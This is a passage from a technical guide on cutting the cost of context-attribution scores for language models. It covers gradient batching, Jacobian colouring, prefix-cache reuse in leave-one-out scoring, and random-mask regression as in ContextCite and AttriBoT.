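|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, forward passes | 21 | 1,001 |
| Gradient times input, backward passes | 200 | 200 |
| Gradient times input, forward-mode passes | 20 | 1,000 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points, backward passes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points, forward-mode passes | 1,000 | 50,000 |

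The rows for backward passes don't include the forward passes that run first. Gradient times input requires 1 forward pass, and integrated gradients requires 50.

Forward mode takes a tenth as many passes as reverse mode for sentences, but reverse mode takes a fifth as many as forward mode for single tokens. Leave-one-out has no column option, because a derivative can't replace an actual removal, but the 21 passes for its summed scores also give every score in the table.

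Software does not always take advantage of this. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, returns leave-one-out scores for the whole response and for each token, but it feeds in the response one token at a time after each altered prompt. Even with a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing the prompt, the example takes 21 × 200 = 4,200 model calls, whereas teacher forcing could process all 21 sequences in a single call. For gradient methods, Captum repeats the whole attribution for each response token, so integrated gradients takes 10,000 forward and backward passes. Forward mode may not be an option, since PyTorch doesn't support it for every operation.

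Captum also doesn't return separate scores for each output token with LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that estimate scores by fitting a regression to many model runs on perturbed inputs. This is a limit of the software, since those runs already produce a log-probability for each output token, and fitting a separate regression for each one would need no further model runs.

Choosing fewer targets also saves computation. At each position, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a logit, a score that is later converted to a probability. A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 words, but each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the entries in the model's final internal vector. The Jacobian of that vector therefore determines the derivatives of all the logits, and computing it takes one backward pass per vector entry, usually a few thousand in total.

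Even that takes a lot of computation, as *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper instead chooses one direction in the final vector and differentiates the vector's component along it, which takes one backward pass. One option is the direction in which a small change most alters the whole predicted distribution. Another is the direction of the vector itself, which controls how confident the prediction is. These two options outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They measure something different from a table of individual words, but it is often more useful when several next words would be equally good.

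### Adding over a batch and adding over positions

Adding outputs before a backward pass usually mixes their gradients. The gradients stay separate when the outputs come from different sequences in a batch, because no output depends on another sequence's input.

Suppose a model computes the square of its input, and a batch contains two sequences with inputs a = 3 and b = 5. The sum of the outputs is a² + b². Its derivative is 2a = 6 with respect to a and 2b = 10 with respect to b. These are the same gradients we would get by differentiating each output separately, because each output depends only on its own input.

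Now let a = 3 and b = 5 be the inputs at two positions in one sequence. In a causal model, the first output can depend only on a, but the second can depend on both. If the outputs are a² and ab, the derivative of their sum with respect to a is 2a + b = 11. The first output contributes 6 and the second contributes 5, but the backward pass returns only the total. The derivative with respect to b is 3, which comes entirely from the second output because the first doesn't depend on b.

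The documentation for PyTorch's basic gradient function, *torch.autograd.grad*, states that the function returns the sum of the gradients of the outputs. A user who passes in 200 log-probabilities with equal weights therefore gets the summed-target scores of the previous section instead of 200 separate sets. PyTorch gives no warning when this happens.

The difference in the number of passes can be large. In *How to calculate Jacobians for a batch*, a PyTorch forum discussion, a user wanted the derivatives of three outputs with respect to three inputs for each of 1,024 samples. If the samples are independent, this takes three backward passes, one for each output summed over the batch. But the user's model had attention between samples, so every output could depend on every sample, and the calculation required 3,072 backward passes, one for each output of each sample. The user's real batch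 had about a million samples, and the code could not handle the extra dimension.

Attention rarely links samples, but other operations can. Batch normalisation links them during training because it rescales each sample using averages over the batch. All sequences also share the network's weights, so a summed backward pass mixes their weight gradients, which methods for scoring training examples need separately.

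Independent sequences work well for multiple-choice questions because each answer option already needs its own sequence, made up of the question followed by that option. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution scores, uses gradient times input to score every question token against the log-probability of each option. For a question with four options, the four sequences can go into one batch, and one backward pass from the sum of the options' log-probabilities produces the scores for all four.

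The same method could give separate scores for the 200 response tokens in the running example. The batch would hold 200 copies of the prompt and response, each with a different token as its target. One backward call on the sum of the targets would then return 200 separate gradients. But the forward computation is the same for every copy, so 199 of the 200 forward passes are redundant.

### Many backward passes from one forward pass

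A single stored forward pass is enough for all 200 targets. The backward pass multiplies a vector by the local derivatives of each operation in turn, and those derivatives depend only on the forward pass. Changing the target changes only the starting vector, so software can stack many starting vectors and propagate them back through the network together.

PyTorch can batch the backward passes with vmap, a function that turns a loop over inputs into operations on a batch. The user can apply vmap to the backward step directly, call jacrev, which does both, or set the option is_grads_batched in the basic gradient function. In PyTorch's tutorial, a loop over the 16 outputs of a small layer took 1.39 milliseconds, and the batched version took 0.38. Nearly all of that gain must come from lower overhead and better use of the hardware, because the batched version still does the arithmetic of 16 backward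 passes.

Batching takes more memory because each backward pass has its own gradients, though all the passes share the stored forward values. Suppose each of the 1,200 tokens in the running example has a vector of 4,096 entries. At two bytes per number, the gradient at one layer takes about 10 MB for one target and 2 GB for 200. If the layer also has 32 attention heads and the software builds their attention matrices in full, the gradients of those matrices take about 92 MB for one target and over 18 GB for 200.

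Splitting the targets into smaller groups reduces peak memory use. By default, PyTorch's *torch.func.jacrev* processes all outputs at once, and its documentation recommends the chunk_size setting when memory runs out. A chunk size of 20 would divide the 200 targets into 10 groups and cut the attention figure to under 2 GB, while a chunk size of 1 processes the targets one at a time. The derivatives do not change, but solvax's *Memory-bounded Jacobians*, the guide to a similar tool, warns that different batching can change the rounding, so the results may not match bit for bit.

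It also helps to reduce each group's gradients to scores before starting the next group, because the gradients for all 200 targets contain 983 million numbers, while the table of sentence scores needs only 4,000. The forum discussion suggests saving more by turning off gradients for the model's parameters and for any inputs that don't need scores.

Some code won't run under vmap. PyTorch's *UX Limitations* (2025) lists what it doesn't support:

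- if-statements and loops whose conditions depend on the batched values
- conversion of a batched value to an ordinary number with .item()
- operations whose output size depends on the data, such as finding the non-zero entries of an array
- writing a larger batched result into a smaller unbatched array, or using the out= argument
- random operations, unless the user specifies whether each batch element gets different random values

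These restrictions matter most for forward mode, where vmap has to handle the entire model. In jacrev, vmap covers only the backward step, so an if-statement in the forward pass causes no trouble, but a custom backward function might. A chunk size of 1 avoids the restrictions. PyTorch labels is_grads_batched experimental and warns of "performance cliffs", so timing it against a loop is worthwhile.

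### Adding outputs that share no inputs

Batching still requires one backward pass per target, but some models need fewer. If two outputs share no inputs, as with separate sequences in a batch, their gradients are nonzero at different inputs, so one backward pass from their sum returns both. The ICLR guide traces this idea to Curtis, Powell and Reid in 1974.

The task is to divide the outputs into as few groups as possible so that no two in a group share an input. This is a graph-colouring problem in which each output is a point, outputs that share an input are connected, and connected points must have different colours. Each colour then takes one backward pass. Inputs can also be grouped, with one forward-mode pass per group, if no output depends on two inputs in the same group. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2025) states this condition more precisely. If an input has a non-zero derivative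 for some output, no other input in its group may have one for that output, because the pass would add the two derivatives together.

Finding the smallest number of colours is hard in general, but a greedy method usually does well. It takes the points in some order and gives each the first colour that none of its neighbours has.

#### A convolutional model on a stream

A convolutional model might read a stream of 1,000 sensor readings and make a prediction at every step. It applies the same small filter at every position, so each prediction depends only on a limited window, here the current reading and the 47 before it. Padding at the start of the stream lets the model make predictions at the first steps too.

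Two predictions share a reading only if they are fewer than 48 steps apart, so predictions 1, 49, 97 and so on can form one group. For example, prediction 49 uses readings 2 to 49, and prediction 97 uses readings 50 to 97. The second group contains predictions 2, 50, 98 and so on, and the pattern continues up to the 48th group. Each group has 20 or 21 predictions, and 48 backward passes replace 1,000.

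The results are simple to separate because, in each pass, the gradient at a given reading belongs to the first prediction in the group at or after that reading. In the first group, for example, the gradient at reading 30 belongs to prediction 49.

Every grouping needs at least 48 colours, because predictions 48 to 95 all use reading 48 and so must all have different colours. That number doesn't grow with the length of the stream, so a million readings would still take 48 backward passes, although each pass would be longer. Extra sensors don't add backward passes either, but 10 sensors would take 480 forward-mode passes, because each sensor's reading is a separate source.

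#### Comparison with separate windows

A simpler alternative is to cut the stream into 1,000 overlapping windows of 48 readings, one for each prediction, and run them as a batch. Each prediction then depends only on its own window, so one backward call from the sum of the predictions returns a separate gradient for each. The table below shows how many time steps the model processes in each direction.

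| Approach | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length backward pass per prediction | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Colouring, with 48 full-length backward passes | 1,000 | 48,000 |
| Batch of 1,000 windows | 48,000 | 48,000 |

Colouring takes about a twentieth of the work of the first approach, but it has little advantage over the windows. Both need the same backward work, so colouring saves only the repeated forward work. If a forward and a backward step take equal computation, the total is 49,000 for colouring and 96,000 for the windows.

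Even this twofold difference can disappear, because only the last prediction in each window matters, so later layers can process fewer and fewer positions. With many small, equal filters, this trimming roughly halves the work for the windows, to about the same amount as for colouring. Colouring still stores far fewer forward values because it processes the stream only once.

*Computing Sparse Jacobians and Hessians Using Algorithmic Differentiation* (2021) describes a third option that needs no colouring. It runs a backward pass for each output but visits only the operations that output depends on. On the stream, this would need only one forward pass, as colouring does, and would reduce the backward work, as the windows do. It requires software that can skip the other operations, whereas colouring works with ordinary backward passes.

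#### How much colouring saves elsewhere

For less regular models, software has to find out which outputs depend on which inputs before it can colour them. One method runs the model's operations on sets of input labels instead of numbers, which gives each output a list of the inputs that can affect it. *asdex* (2026), Adrian Hill's package for the JAX library, uses this method. In its example, a function takes squared differences between neighbouring entries in a list of 50. The package recovers the full 49-by-50 table in 2 forward-mode passes, instead of 49 backward or 50 forward-mode passes.

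The speedup is much smaller in other cases. *NaN-Propagation* (2025) applied colouring to a model of aircraft wing weight with 38 inputs. The dependencies overlapped so much that the inputs still needed 25 groups, which gave an estimated speedup of 1.52 times.

Finding the dependencies and colouring them also takes time. In the ICLR Blogposts guide's tests, colouring gave no benefit for very small inputs. For medium-sized inputs it helped only if the same grouping was reused for many calculations, and for very large ones it helped even for a single calculation. A convolutional model on a stream needs little of this preparation because its dependency pattern is known in advance.

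### Why colouring fails for full attention

In a transformer with full causal attention, the output at each step can depend on every earlier input, so all outputs share the first input and no two can have the same colour. The 200 response tokens in the running example all depend on the whole prompt, so they need 200 backward passes. Grouping the inputs doesn't help, because the last output depends on all of them.

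The causal mask makes nearly half of the table zero, but the 2,016 predictions of Yadav and Subbian's model still need 2,016 colours. More elaborate schemes that combine backward and forward-mode passes would still need at least 1,009 passes to recover every entry, because the table for a single measurement has about 2.03 million entries that can be non-zero and each pass returns at most 2,016 numbers.

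Limiting attention to a local window makes colouring possible in principle, but information can travel further with each layer. If each layer can attend to the previous 4,095 tokens, information can travel 131,040 tokens through 32 layers. Colouring would save model calls only if the sequence were longer than that.

Treating small gradients as zeros could cause a substantial error, because the ignored gradients can add up. Yadav and Subbian found that gradient methods gave most of the credit to the current time step and almost none to earlier steps. If we ignored everything more than 47 steps back, 48 colours would be enough for their model too. But each group would contain 42 predictions, and the first measurement can affect all of them. For that measurement, the backward pass would add the 41 gradients treated as zeros to the score for the nearest prediction.

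## Running many perturbed inputs together

Removal methods take one sequence pass per altered prompt, but the passes are independent, so many can run in one model call. The altered prompts also share most of their text, so the passes can reuse some of the same computation.

### Leave-one-out step by step

The running example has a 1,000-token prompt in 20 sentences and a 200-token response. Leave-one-out scoring then works as follows:

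1. Convert the prompt and response to tokens, and record which tokens belong to each sentence.
2. Make 20 copies of the prompt, each without one sentence, and append the response to every copy. Deleting tokens is safer than deleting text, because converting the edited text again can produce different tokens around the gap.
3. Sort the copies by length and divide them into batches that fit in memory.
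4. Add padding tokens to the end of the shorter copies so that all sequences in a batch have the same length, and mark the padding in a mask.
5. Run the model on each batch with gradient tracking turned off.
6. Read the log-probability of each response token from the output one position before it.
7. Subtract these values from the ones for the full prompt. Each difference is one sentence's score for one response token, and the 200 differences add up to the sentence's score for the whole response.

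Padding at the end doesn't change a causal model's scores, apart from rounding, because no earlier token receives information from it. But it wastes some computation. If the sentences had between 10 and 90 tokens, the copies would have between 1,110 and 1,190, and padding them all to 1,190 would add about 3% to the total. The waste is larger, and sorting helps most, when the sources are whole documents of very different lengths.

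Memory limits the batch size, and the model's outputs can take up much of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per number, the outputs at every position of the 20 copies take 9.2 GB. Only the 200 positions in each copy that predict response tokens are needed, and their outputs take 1.6 GB.

### Settings in Captum and Inseq

The class that does this in Captum is FeatureAblation. According to Captum's *Feature Ablation*, the documentation page for the class, its setting perturbations_per_eval controls how many altered copies go into each model call. The default is 1. Captum also runs the unaltered input once, in a separate call, so

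calls = 1 + (number of sources ÷ perturbations_per_eval, rounded up)

Scoring the 20 sentences takes 21 model calls by default, 3 with a setting of 10, and 2 with a setting of 20. Another setting, feature_mask, groups parts of the input, such as all the tokens of a sentence, so that Captum removes them together.

Batching works only if the model function returns a separate result for each altered copy of the input. If the function instead returns the average loss over its batch, 10 altered copies produce one number, which isn't enough to recover 10 separate effects. For functions like this, perturbations_per_eval has to stay at 1. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* has the same rule.

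On the first batch, Captum checks that the first dimension of the model's output grows in proportion to the batch size, and stops with an error if it doesn't. If the perturbed inputs influence one another inside the model, for example through batch normalisation in training mode, the output still has the right shape and passes the check, but the scores are wrong.

Captum's wrapper for language models, LLMAttribution, has this limitation because its published source code builds one prompt at a time and always returns a single row. Any setting above 1 should therefore fail the shape check. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, setting forward_in_tokens to False runs the prompt and response in one pass instead of going token by token, the default, although the logits may differ slightly. This reduces the running example from 4,200 calls to 21. The wrapper's cache setting doesn't reduce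 the number further, because it reuses the prompt only between response tokens, not between altered prompts.

Using fewer than 21 calls requires a custom function. The user can give FeatureAblation an input of 20 ones, one per sentence, with a baseline of 0. The function receives a row of ones and zeros for each copy of the input, builds and pads the matching prompts, runs them together and returns a row of 200 log-probabilities for each prompt. With perturbations_per_eval set to 20, two calls produce all 4,000 scores.

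Inseq's batch_size setting splits a collection of input texts into batches, so it does not batch the altered copies of a single prompt. Inseq also processes texts one at a time, regardless of this setting, in several situations. These include using LIME and, for decoder-only models (the usual design for chatbots), analyzing a response that the user supplies instead of one the model generates.

For removal scores, Inseq wraps Captum's Occlusion class and passes extra arguments to it, so perturbations_per_eval should be available. By default, Inseq replaces one token at a time and repeats this for every generated token, so the running example would take more than 200,000 sequence passes, compared with 1,001 under teacher forcing. Inseq also returns the absolute values of these scores, which hides whether a token made the output more or less likely.

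### Reusing the text before the gap

Batching does not change the amount of arithmetic. AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues' system for leave-one-out scoring, reduces the arithmetic by reusing the key-value cache.

Suppose the context has n sources of T tokens each. Each altered prompt contains n − 1 sources, so the n altered prompts contain n(n − 1)T context tokens in total. When source i is missing, the i − 1 sources before it are the same as in the full prompt. The causal mask ensures that their keys and values are the same too, so the model only has to process the n − i sources after the gap. The total is

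T × [(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 0] = n(n − 1)T / 2

This is half the original number. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.

The response comes after every gap, however, so the model has to process it again each time. In the running example, the numbers of tokens are:

| Sentence removed | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10th | 1,150 | 700 |
| 20th | 1,150 | 200 |
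| Total for all 20 | 23,000 | 13,500 |

Caching saves 9,500 tokens, or 41%. The saving would be 49% with a 20-token response and 24% with a 1,000-token response. Any question that follows the context adds to the repeated part. Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that the question comes first and its cache can be reused, but their prompt templates put the question after the context.

The saving also depends on where the sources are in the prompt. Suppose a prompt begins with 10,000 tokens of fixed text, and only the ten 50-token sentences after it need scores. With a 200-token response, the ten runs process 106,500 tokens without caching and 4,250 with it, about 25 times fewer.

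Caching helps much less with methods that remove many sources at once. ContextCite removes about half of the sources at random in each run, so on average only one source remains before the first removed one. In the running example, caching would save about 50 of the 700 tokens in a typical run.

#### Padding can cancel the saving

With caching, the runs have very different lengths. The run without the first sentence has 1,150 new tokens and the run without the last has 200. Padding all 20 to the same length gives 20 × 1,150 = 23,000 positions, exactly as many as before. Four batches of five neighbouring sentences are much better:

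5 × (1,150 + 900 + 650 + 400) = 15,500

Using more batches brings the total closer to 13,500 but leaves less work to do in parallel. Caching also adds a round because the full prompt must be processed first, unless its cache was kept from generating the response.

Some serving systems find shared prefixes automatically. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes how one of them, SGLang, stores past requests in a tree whose branches split where the texts differ. SGLang matches each new request against the tree and reuses everything stored for the matching prefix. If the full prompt goes in first, SGLang reuses the unchanged prefix of each altered prompt without special code.

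#### Why the text after the gap needs recomputing

*Context Language Models* proposes also reusing the keys and values after the gap when editing long contexts. This method, called Suffix Cache Reuse, only approximates a fresh computation, as the paper notes. The approximation is especially risky for attribution. If the removed sentence introduces Marie Curie and the next begins with "She", the stored vectors for "She" may already contain information about Curie. The model could still use that information after the removal, so the removed sentence would seem less important than it was.

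Blocking attention to a sentence does not fully hide it in some newer models. *Jevidence* (2026) points out that Qwen models with linear-attention layers have no attention weights to block in those layers, so a hidden token still influences the output. Deleting or replacing the tokens avoids this. Prefixes can still be reused, but linear-attention layers keep a running summary of the text instead of separate entries for each token, so the software has to save a copy of that summary at each sentence boundary.

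### Two-stage search and smaller models

AttriBoT's other techniques can save more, but they change the scores. In the table, "exact" means exact apart from rounding.

| Technique | Scores | Possible reduction in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Batching altered prompts | Exact | None |
| Reusing cached prefixes | Exact | Up to 2 times if sources of equal length fill the context, more after a long fixed opening |
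| Searching paragraphs, then sentences | Approximate | About the number of sentences per paragraph, for long contexts |
| Scoring with a smaller model | Approximate | Ratio of the model sizes |
| Screening with a smaller model, then rescoring | Approximate | Close to the ratio of the model sizes, for long contexts |

AttriBoT searches in two stages. It first removes each paragraph in turn and keeps the few with the highest scores. It then joins these into a shorter context and removes their sentences one at a time. Suppose the 20 sentences form five paragraphs of four sentences each, and the search keeps two paragraphs. The first stage takes five runs of 1,000 tokens. The second takes one run of 600 tokens for the shortened prompt and eight of 550 for the removals. The total is 10,000 tokens, compared with 23,000 for removing each sentence from the full context. Caching prefixes reduces the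 two-stage total to 6,600.

The second stage can't start until the first has finished, so the search takes at least two rounds. The second stage's scores also measure something slightly different, because they give each sentence's effect when most of the document is already missing.

The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two. The assumption can still fail in individual cases. A paragraph with one sentence that supports the response and another that opposes it may score near zero, and the search would then discard both sentences. The search may also discard both copies of a repeated fact, so Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates first.

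The large model writes the response, and a smaller proxy model computes the probability of that response with and without each source. The proxy doesn't have to be able to write the response itself. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduces the operations by a factor of about 9, and using a 1-billion-parameter model reduces them by a factor of 70.

**Screening and rescoring.** The proxy scores every source, and the large model rescores only the highest-ranked ones in a shortened context. Keeping 10 of 41 sources with an 8-billion-parameter proxy takes about one-sixth as many operations as exact scoring, according to Liu and colleagues' formula. In their tests, the top 10 included 85% of the sources that stood out in the large model's scores. Rescoring can't recover the other 15%, because the proxy has already excluded them.

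### How well AttriBoT's shortcuts work

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on question answering. The main target model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and they repeated the tests with Qwen 2.5, which has 72 billion.

| Dataset | Examples | Sources per example | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (Wikipedia articles) | 1,000 | 50 sentences | 1,592 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 1,000 | 41 sentences | 1,249 |
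| QASPER (scientific papers) | 998 | 38 paragraphs | 4,116 |

They computed exact leave-one-out scores for every example and used a statistical outlier test to identify the important sources, those with unusually high scores. They then used average precision to measure how close each fast method came to ranking those sources at the top. For each important source, average precision computes the share of sources ranked at or above it that are important, then averages these shares. If there are two important sources, ranked first and fourth, the result is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

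With Llama, none of the competing methods (ContextCite, attention weights, the gradient norm and the similarity between sentence embeddings) was both faster and more accurate than the AttriBoT variants on any of the three datasets. AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. The fastest variants were over 300 times faster than exact scoring and about 30 times faster than generating the response. The results with Qwen were similar, except that attention weights did unexpectedly well.

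The small model should come from the same family as the large one. Using Mistral or Qwen models with 7 billion parameters as stand-ins for Llama still worked, but it made the scores somewhat less accurate.

HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences that contain the needed facts. A 300-fold speedup lowered average precision against these labels by only 10%. It probably reduced agreement with the large model's own behaviour by more, because Liu and colleagues report that their shortcuts agreed better with the human labels than with the large model's exact scores.

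The tests also don't measure whether the scores are the right size, because average precision measures only how well they rank the most important sources. To keep exact scoring feasible, Liu and colleagues cut the SQuAD articles to 10 paragraphs and left out papers with 60 or more. The evidence is therefore weakest for very long contexts, where the shortcuts would save the most.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that such shortcuts have no formal accuracy guarantee and can fail when sources interact. They propose an algorithm with such a guarantee, under an assumption about how quickly interactions fade. It needs fewer model evaluations than there are sources.

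### Packing altered prompts into one sequence

Padding is unnecessary if the altered prompts go into one long sequence instead of separate rows. The full prompt comes first, followed by the recomputed part of each altered prompt, and a mask keeps these recomputed parts from influencing one another.

*Read Once, Answer Many* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2026) uses this layout to answer many questions about one document. Document tokens are labeled −1, and each question's tokens are labeled with that question's number. A token can attend to an earlier token only if the earlier one is part of the document or has the same label. Each question's position numbers continue from the end of the document, so the model processes each question as if it were the only one.

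Zhao and Flanigan tested this design on question answering rather than attribution, but leave-one-out scoring could use it with a stricter mask. The part for sentence i would contain the sentences after i and the response. It could attend to itself and to sentences 1 to i − 1 of the full prompt, but not to the rest of the prompt. Its positions would continue from the end of sentence i − 1. The 20 parts would total exactly 13,500 tokens, without padding.

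However, packing too many questions into one request slows Zhao and Flanigan's software, because it still scans the tokens that the mask blocks. For the 20 altered prompts, if a model of width 4,096 scanned every token, attention would add about 30% to the computation, compared with about 2% for separate runs. Skipping blocked regions, or using a few medium-sized packs instead of one large one, would reduce this overhead.

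Zhao and Flanigan's speedups probably won't carry over in full. With 64 to 256 questions per document, their method ran CodeLlama-7B 3.7 times faster than SGLang on one graphics processor and about 6 times faster on another, even though SGLang had already cached the document. The gain was 1.3 to 1.9 times on models whose attention heads share keys and values, which leaves less to read from memory.

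The gain comes during text generation, when each step adds only one token per answer and SGLang rereads the document's stored keys and values for every question. When the response is fixed, a single pass processes hundreds of tokens, so it already uses each read for many tokens. Packing should therefore help most when a method generates a new answer for every altered prompt.

### Shapley values with newly generated answers

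TextGenSHAP, the method of Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, does generate new answers. It estimates Shapley values for question answering over long documents by replacing random sets of tokens with padding and recording which answer the model produces. A source earns credit for every answer that becomes more likely when the source is present:

score of i = average over S of [p(S with i) − p(S without i)]₊

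Here p lists the probability of each possible answer, S is a random set of the other sources, and the subscript ₊ sets negative differences to zero. The scores cover every answer that appears, so nobody has to choose a target answer in advance.

Generating an answer takes one decoder run per token, but the same few answers recur across masked inputs. Enouen and colleagues store these answers in a tree. In their illustration, the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in physics produces "Wilhelm Conrad Rontgen", "Marie Curie" and "Marie Sklodowska Curie" under different masks, and the last two share the branch "Marie".

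For each new mask, one decoder run checks the whole tree of earlier answers. If the most likely token at every step follows a stored branch to its end, that branch is the answer. Otherwise the model generates the answer in the usual way, and the software adds it to the tree. This is speculative decoding with the stored answers as the draft, and it doesn't change the result.

TextGenSHAP also searches in stages, from documents to sentences to words, which makes its scores approximate. The table shows the time to explain one example with 10 documents and 100 random orders, using the strictest screening thresholds.

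| Model | Ordinary sampling | Staged search | Staged search and answer tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 12.3 hours | 49 minutes | 10 minutes |
| T5-XXL | 20.3 hours | 1.96 hours | 1.10 hours |

The approximate search provides most of the speedup, with factors of 15 and 10. The answer tree, which is exact, adds factors of 4.9 and 1.8.

A third technique requires a model such as Fusion-in-Decoder, in which an encoder reads each document separately and a decoder then combines them. Removing one document can't change how the encoder represents the others, so TextGenSHAP runs the encoder once and hides documents from the decoder. This would be inexact in a decoder-only model, because its representations of later documents contain information from earlier ones.

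Encoding the documents once, instead of once for each altered input, cut the time to compute document scores from 5.25 minutes to 2.75. It also freed enough memory to decode 100 altered inputs together, because the software no longer had to store a separate encoding for each one. Decoding them together cut the time to 8.5 seconds, a speedup about ten times as large as the one from sharing the encoding.

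Enouen and colleagues tested how useful the scores are by reranking search results with them. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this raised the area under the recall curve from 84.2 to 88.5, while ranking by attention raised it to 88.4. On a second dataset, MIRACL, the area fell from 80.2 to 77.3. They attribute the drop to missing relevance labels. With extra labels based on a model's answers, reranking with the scores raised the area on MIRACL from 84.5 to 86.4.

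## Choosing which perturbed inputs to run

Leave-one-out uses a separate run for each source, but a run that removes many sources at once gives some information about all of them. If few sources matter, or if the effect of removing several together is about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, a method can score all the sources with fewer runs than there are sources. The number of runs needed depends on the choice of masks, which list the sources each run keeps and removes.

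### One important source among 64

Suppose a prompt has 64 sources, numbered 0 to 63. Exactly one matters, and removing it makes the response much less likely. After one run on the full prompt, removing each source separately takes 64 more runs, which fit in one round.

Halving needs only six more runs. The first removes sources 0 to 31. If the probability of the response falls, the important source is among them, and otherwise it is among sources 32 to 63. Each later run removes half of the remaining candidates from the prompt, until only one candidate is left. But the six runs must happen one after another, because each depends on the previous result. If the hardware can process 64 prompts in the time of one, single removals are six times faster. Halving is faster only when 10 or fewer prompts fit in a batch.

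Six masks chosen in advance can find the important source in a single round. Each source has a six-digit binary number. The first mask removes every source whose first digit is 1, the second removes every source whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mask lowers the probability, the corresponding digit of the important source's number is 1; otherwise it is 0.

| Design | Runs after the full prompt | Rounds |
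|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 64 | 1 |
| Halving | 6 | 6 |
| Binary masks | 6 | 1 |

The binary masks rely heavily on only one source being important. If sources 1 (000001) and 2 (000010) both matter, the masks for the last two digits both lower the probability, which points to source 3 (000011).

All three designs fail when sources are redundant. Suppose sources 5 and 40 state the same fact and either one is enough to produce the response. Removing sources 0 to 31 has no effect because source 40 is still there, so the halving search moves to sources 32 to 63. Its next run restores the first half and removes sources 32 to 47, which has no effect either, because source 5 is back. The search ends at source 63, which is irrelevant. If the search permanently deletes each half it rejects, it finds source 40 but still misses source 5. Single removals give both sources a score of zero, and none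 of the binary masks removes both.

### Random masks and sparse regression

ContextCite handles several important sources with random masks and a regression. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of masks, each of which removes every source independently with probability ½.
2. Run the model on each masked prompt and record the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), called the logit, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
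4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the mask, and use its weights as the scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that favours weights of zero. If yⱼ is the logit for mask j, and vⱼᵢ is 1 when that mask keeps source i and 0 when it removes it, LASSO chooses the weights wᵢ and a constant b to minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvⱼᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where a larger λ sets more weights to zero. Ordinary least squares has no penalty and needs at least one more run than there are sources. With the penalty, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a context of 98 sentences from 32 runs. They point to a known result that the number of masks needed grows as k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. In their tests on news summaries and Wikipedia questions, usually only a few sentences changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more.

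ContextCite saves more computation when there are more sources. For the 20 sentences of the running example, it needs 32 runs and leave-one-out needs 21. Each ContextCite mask removes about half of the prompt, so the two methods still process similar numbers of tokens (22,400 for ContextCite and 24,200 for leave-one-out). For 98 sentences of 50 tokens and a 200-token response, ContextCite processes about 85,000 tokens and leave-one-out processes 500,000.

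Random masks also measure something different from leave-one-out. With enough masks and no penalty, each source's weight approaches its Banzhaf value, which is its average effect over all possible sets of the other sources. This partly solves the redundancy problem. If either of two copies is enough to raise the output by 1, each copy matters only in the half of the masks where the other is missing, so it scores ½ instead of the 0 it gets from leave-one-out. With five copies, each scores only 1/16. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear model to work less well when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on a few masks left out of the fit.

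The ContextCite paper tested its method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets whose average context length ranged from 32 to 166 sentences. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in log-probability. Another, the linear datamodeling score, removed random sets of sentences and compared the actual ranking of their effects with the ranking predicted by the scores. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and text similarity. The datamodeling test somewhat favours ContextCite, because ContextCite is fitted on the same kind of random masks. Scores for single words predicted the effects of removals less well than scores for sentences, perhaps because a response depends on more words than sentences and words depend more strongly on one another.

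### One set of runs for every response token

As with leave-one-out, the runs that score the whole response can also score each of its 200 tokens. Only the regression has to be repeated for each token, which takes little computation compared with running a large model.

With least squares, the scores for the tokens add up exactly. The fitted weights are

w = My

where y lists the measured values, one per mask, and the matrix M depends only on the masks. If y₁ and y₂ hold the log-probabilities of two tokens, then M(y₁ + y₂) = My₁ + My₂, so fitting the sum gives the sum of the separate fits.

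LASSO breaks this equality. When the masks are uncorrelated, it moves each least-squares weight toward zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller weight to zero. Suppose that amount is 0.4 and a source has a least-squares weight of 0.3 for each of two tokens. Separate fits set both weights to 0, while a single fit to the sum gives a weight of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. ContextCite's logits cause a further mismatch because the logit of a product of probabilities isn't the sum of their logits.

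ContextCite's penalty lets it work with few runs but also prevents its scores from adding up. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, keeps the scores additive and still gives an answer when there are fewer runs than sources. But it tends to spread credit over many sources. For example, if every mask happens to keep or remove two sources together, ridge regression gives them equal scores even if only one matters.

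The targets can still share runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same masked runs for every statement in a response, so each further statement adds very little computation. Fitting each statement separately may also be more accurate than fitting the whole response at once, because a single statement usually depends on fewer sources. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a similar design to give each retrieved document a Shapley-style score for each generated token. It runs the model on a fixed number of document subsets and feeds the original response back in each time.

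### Searching in rounds

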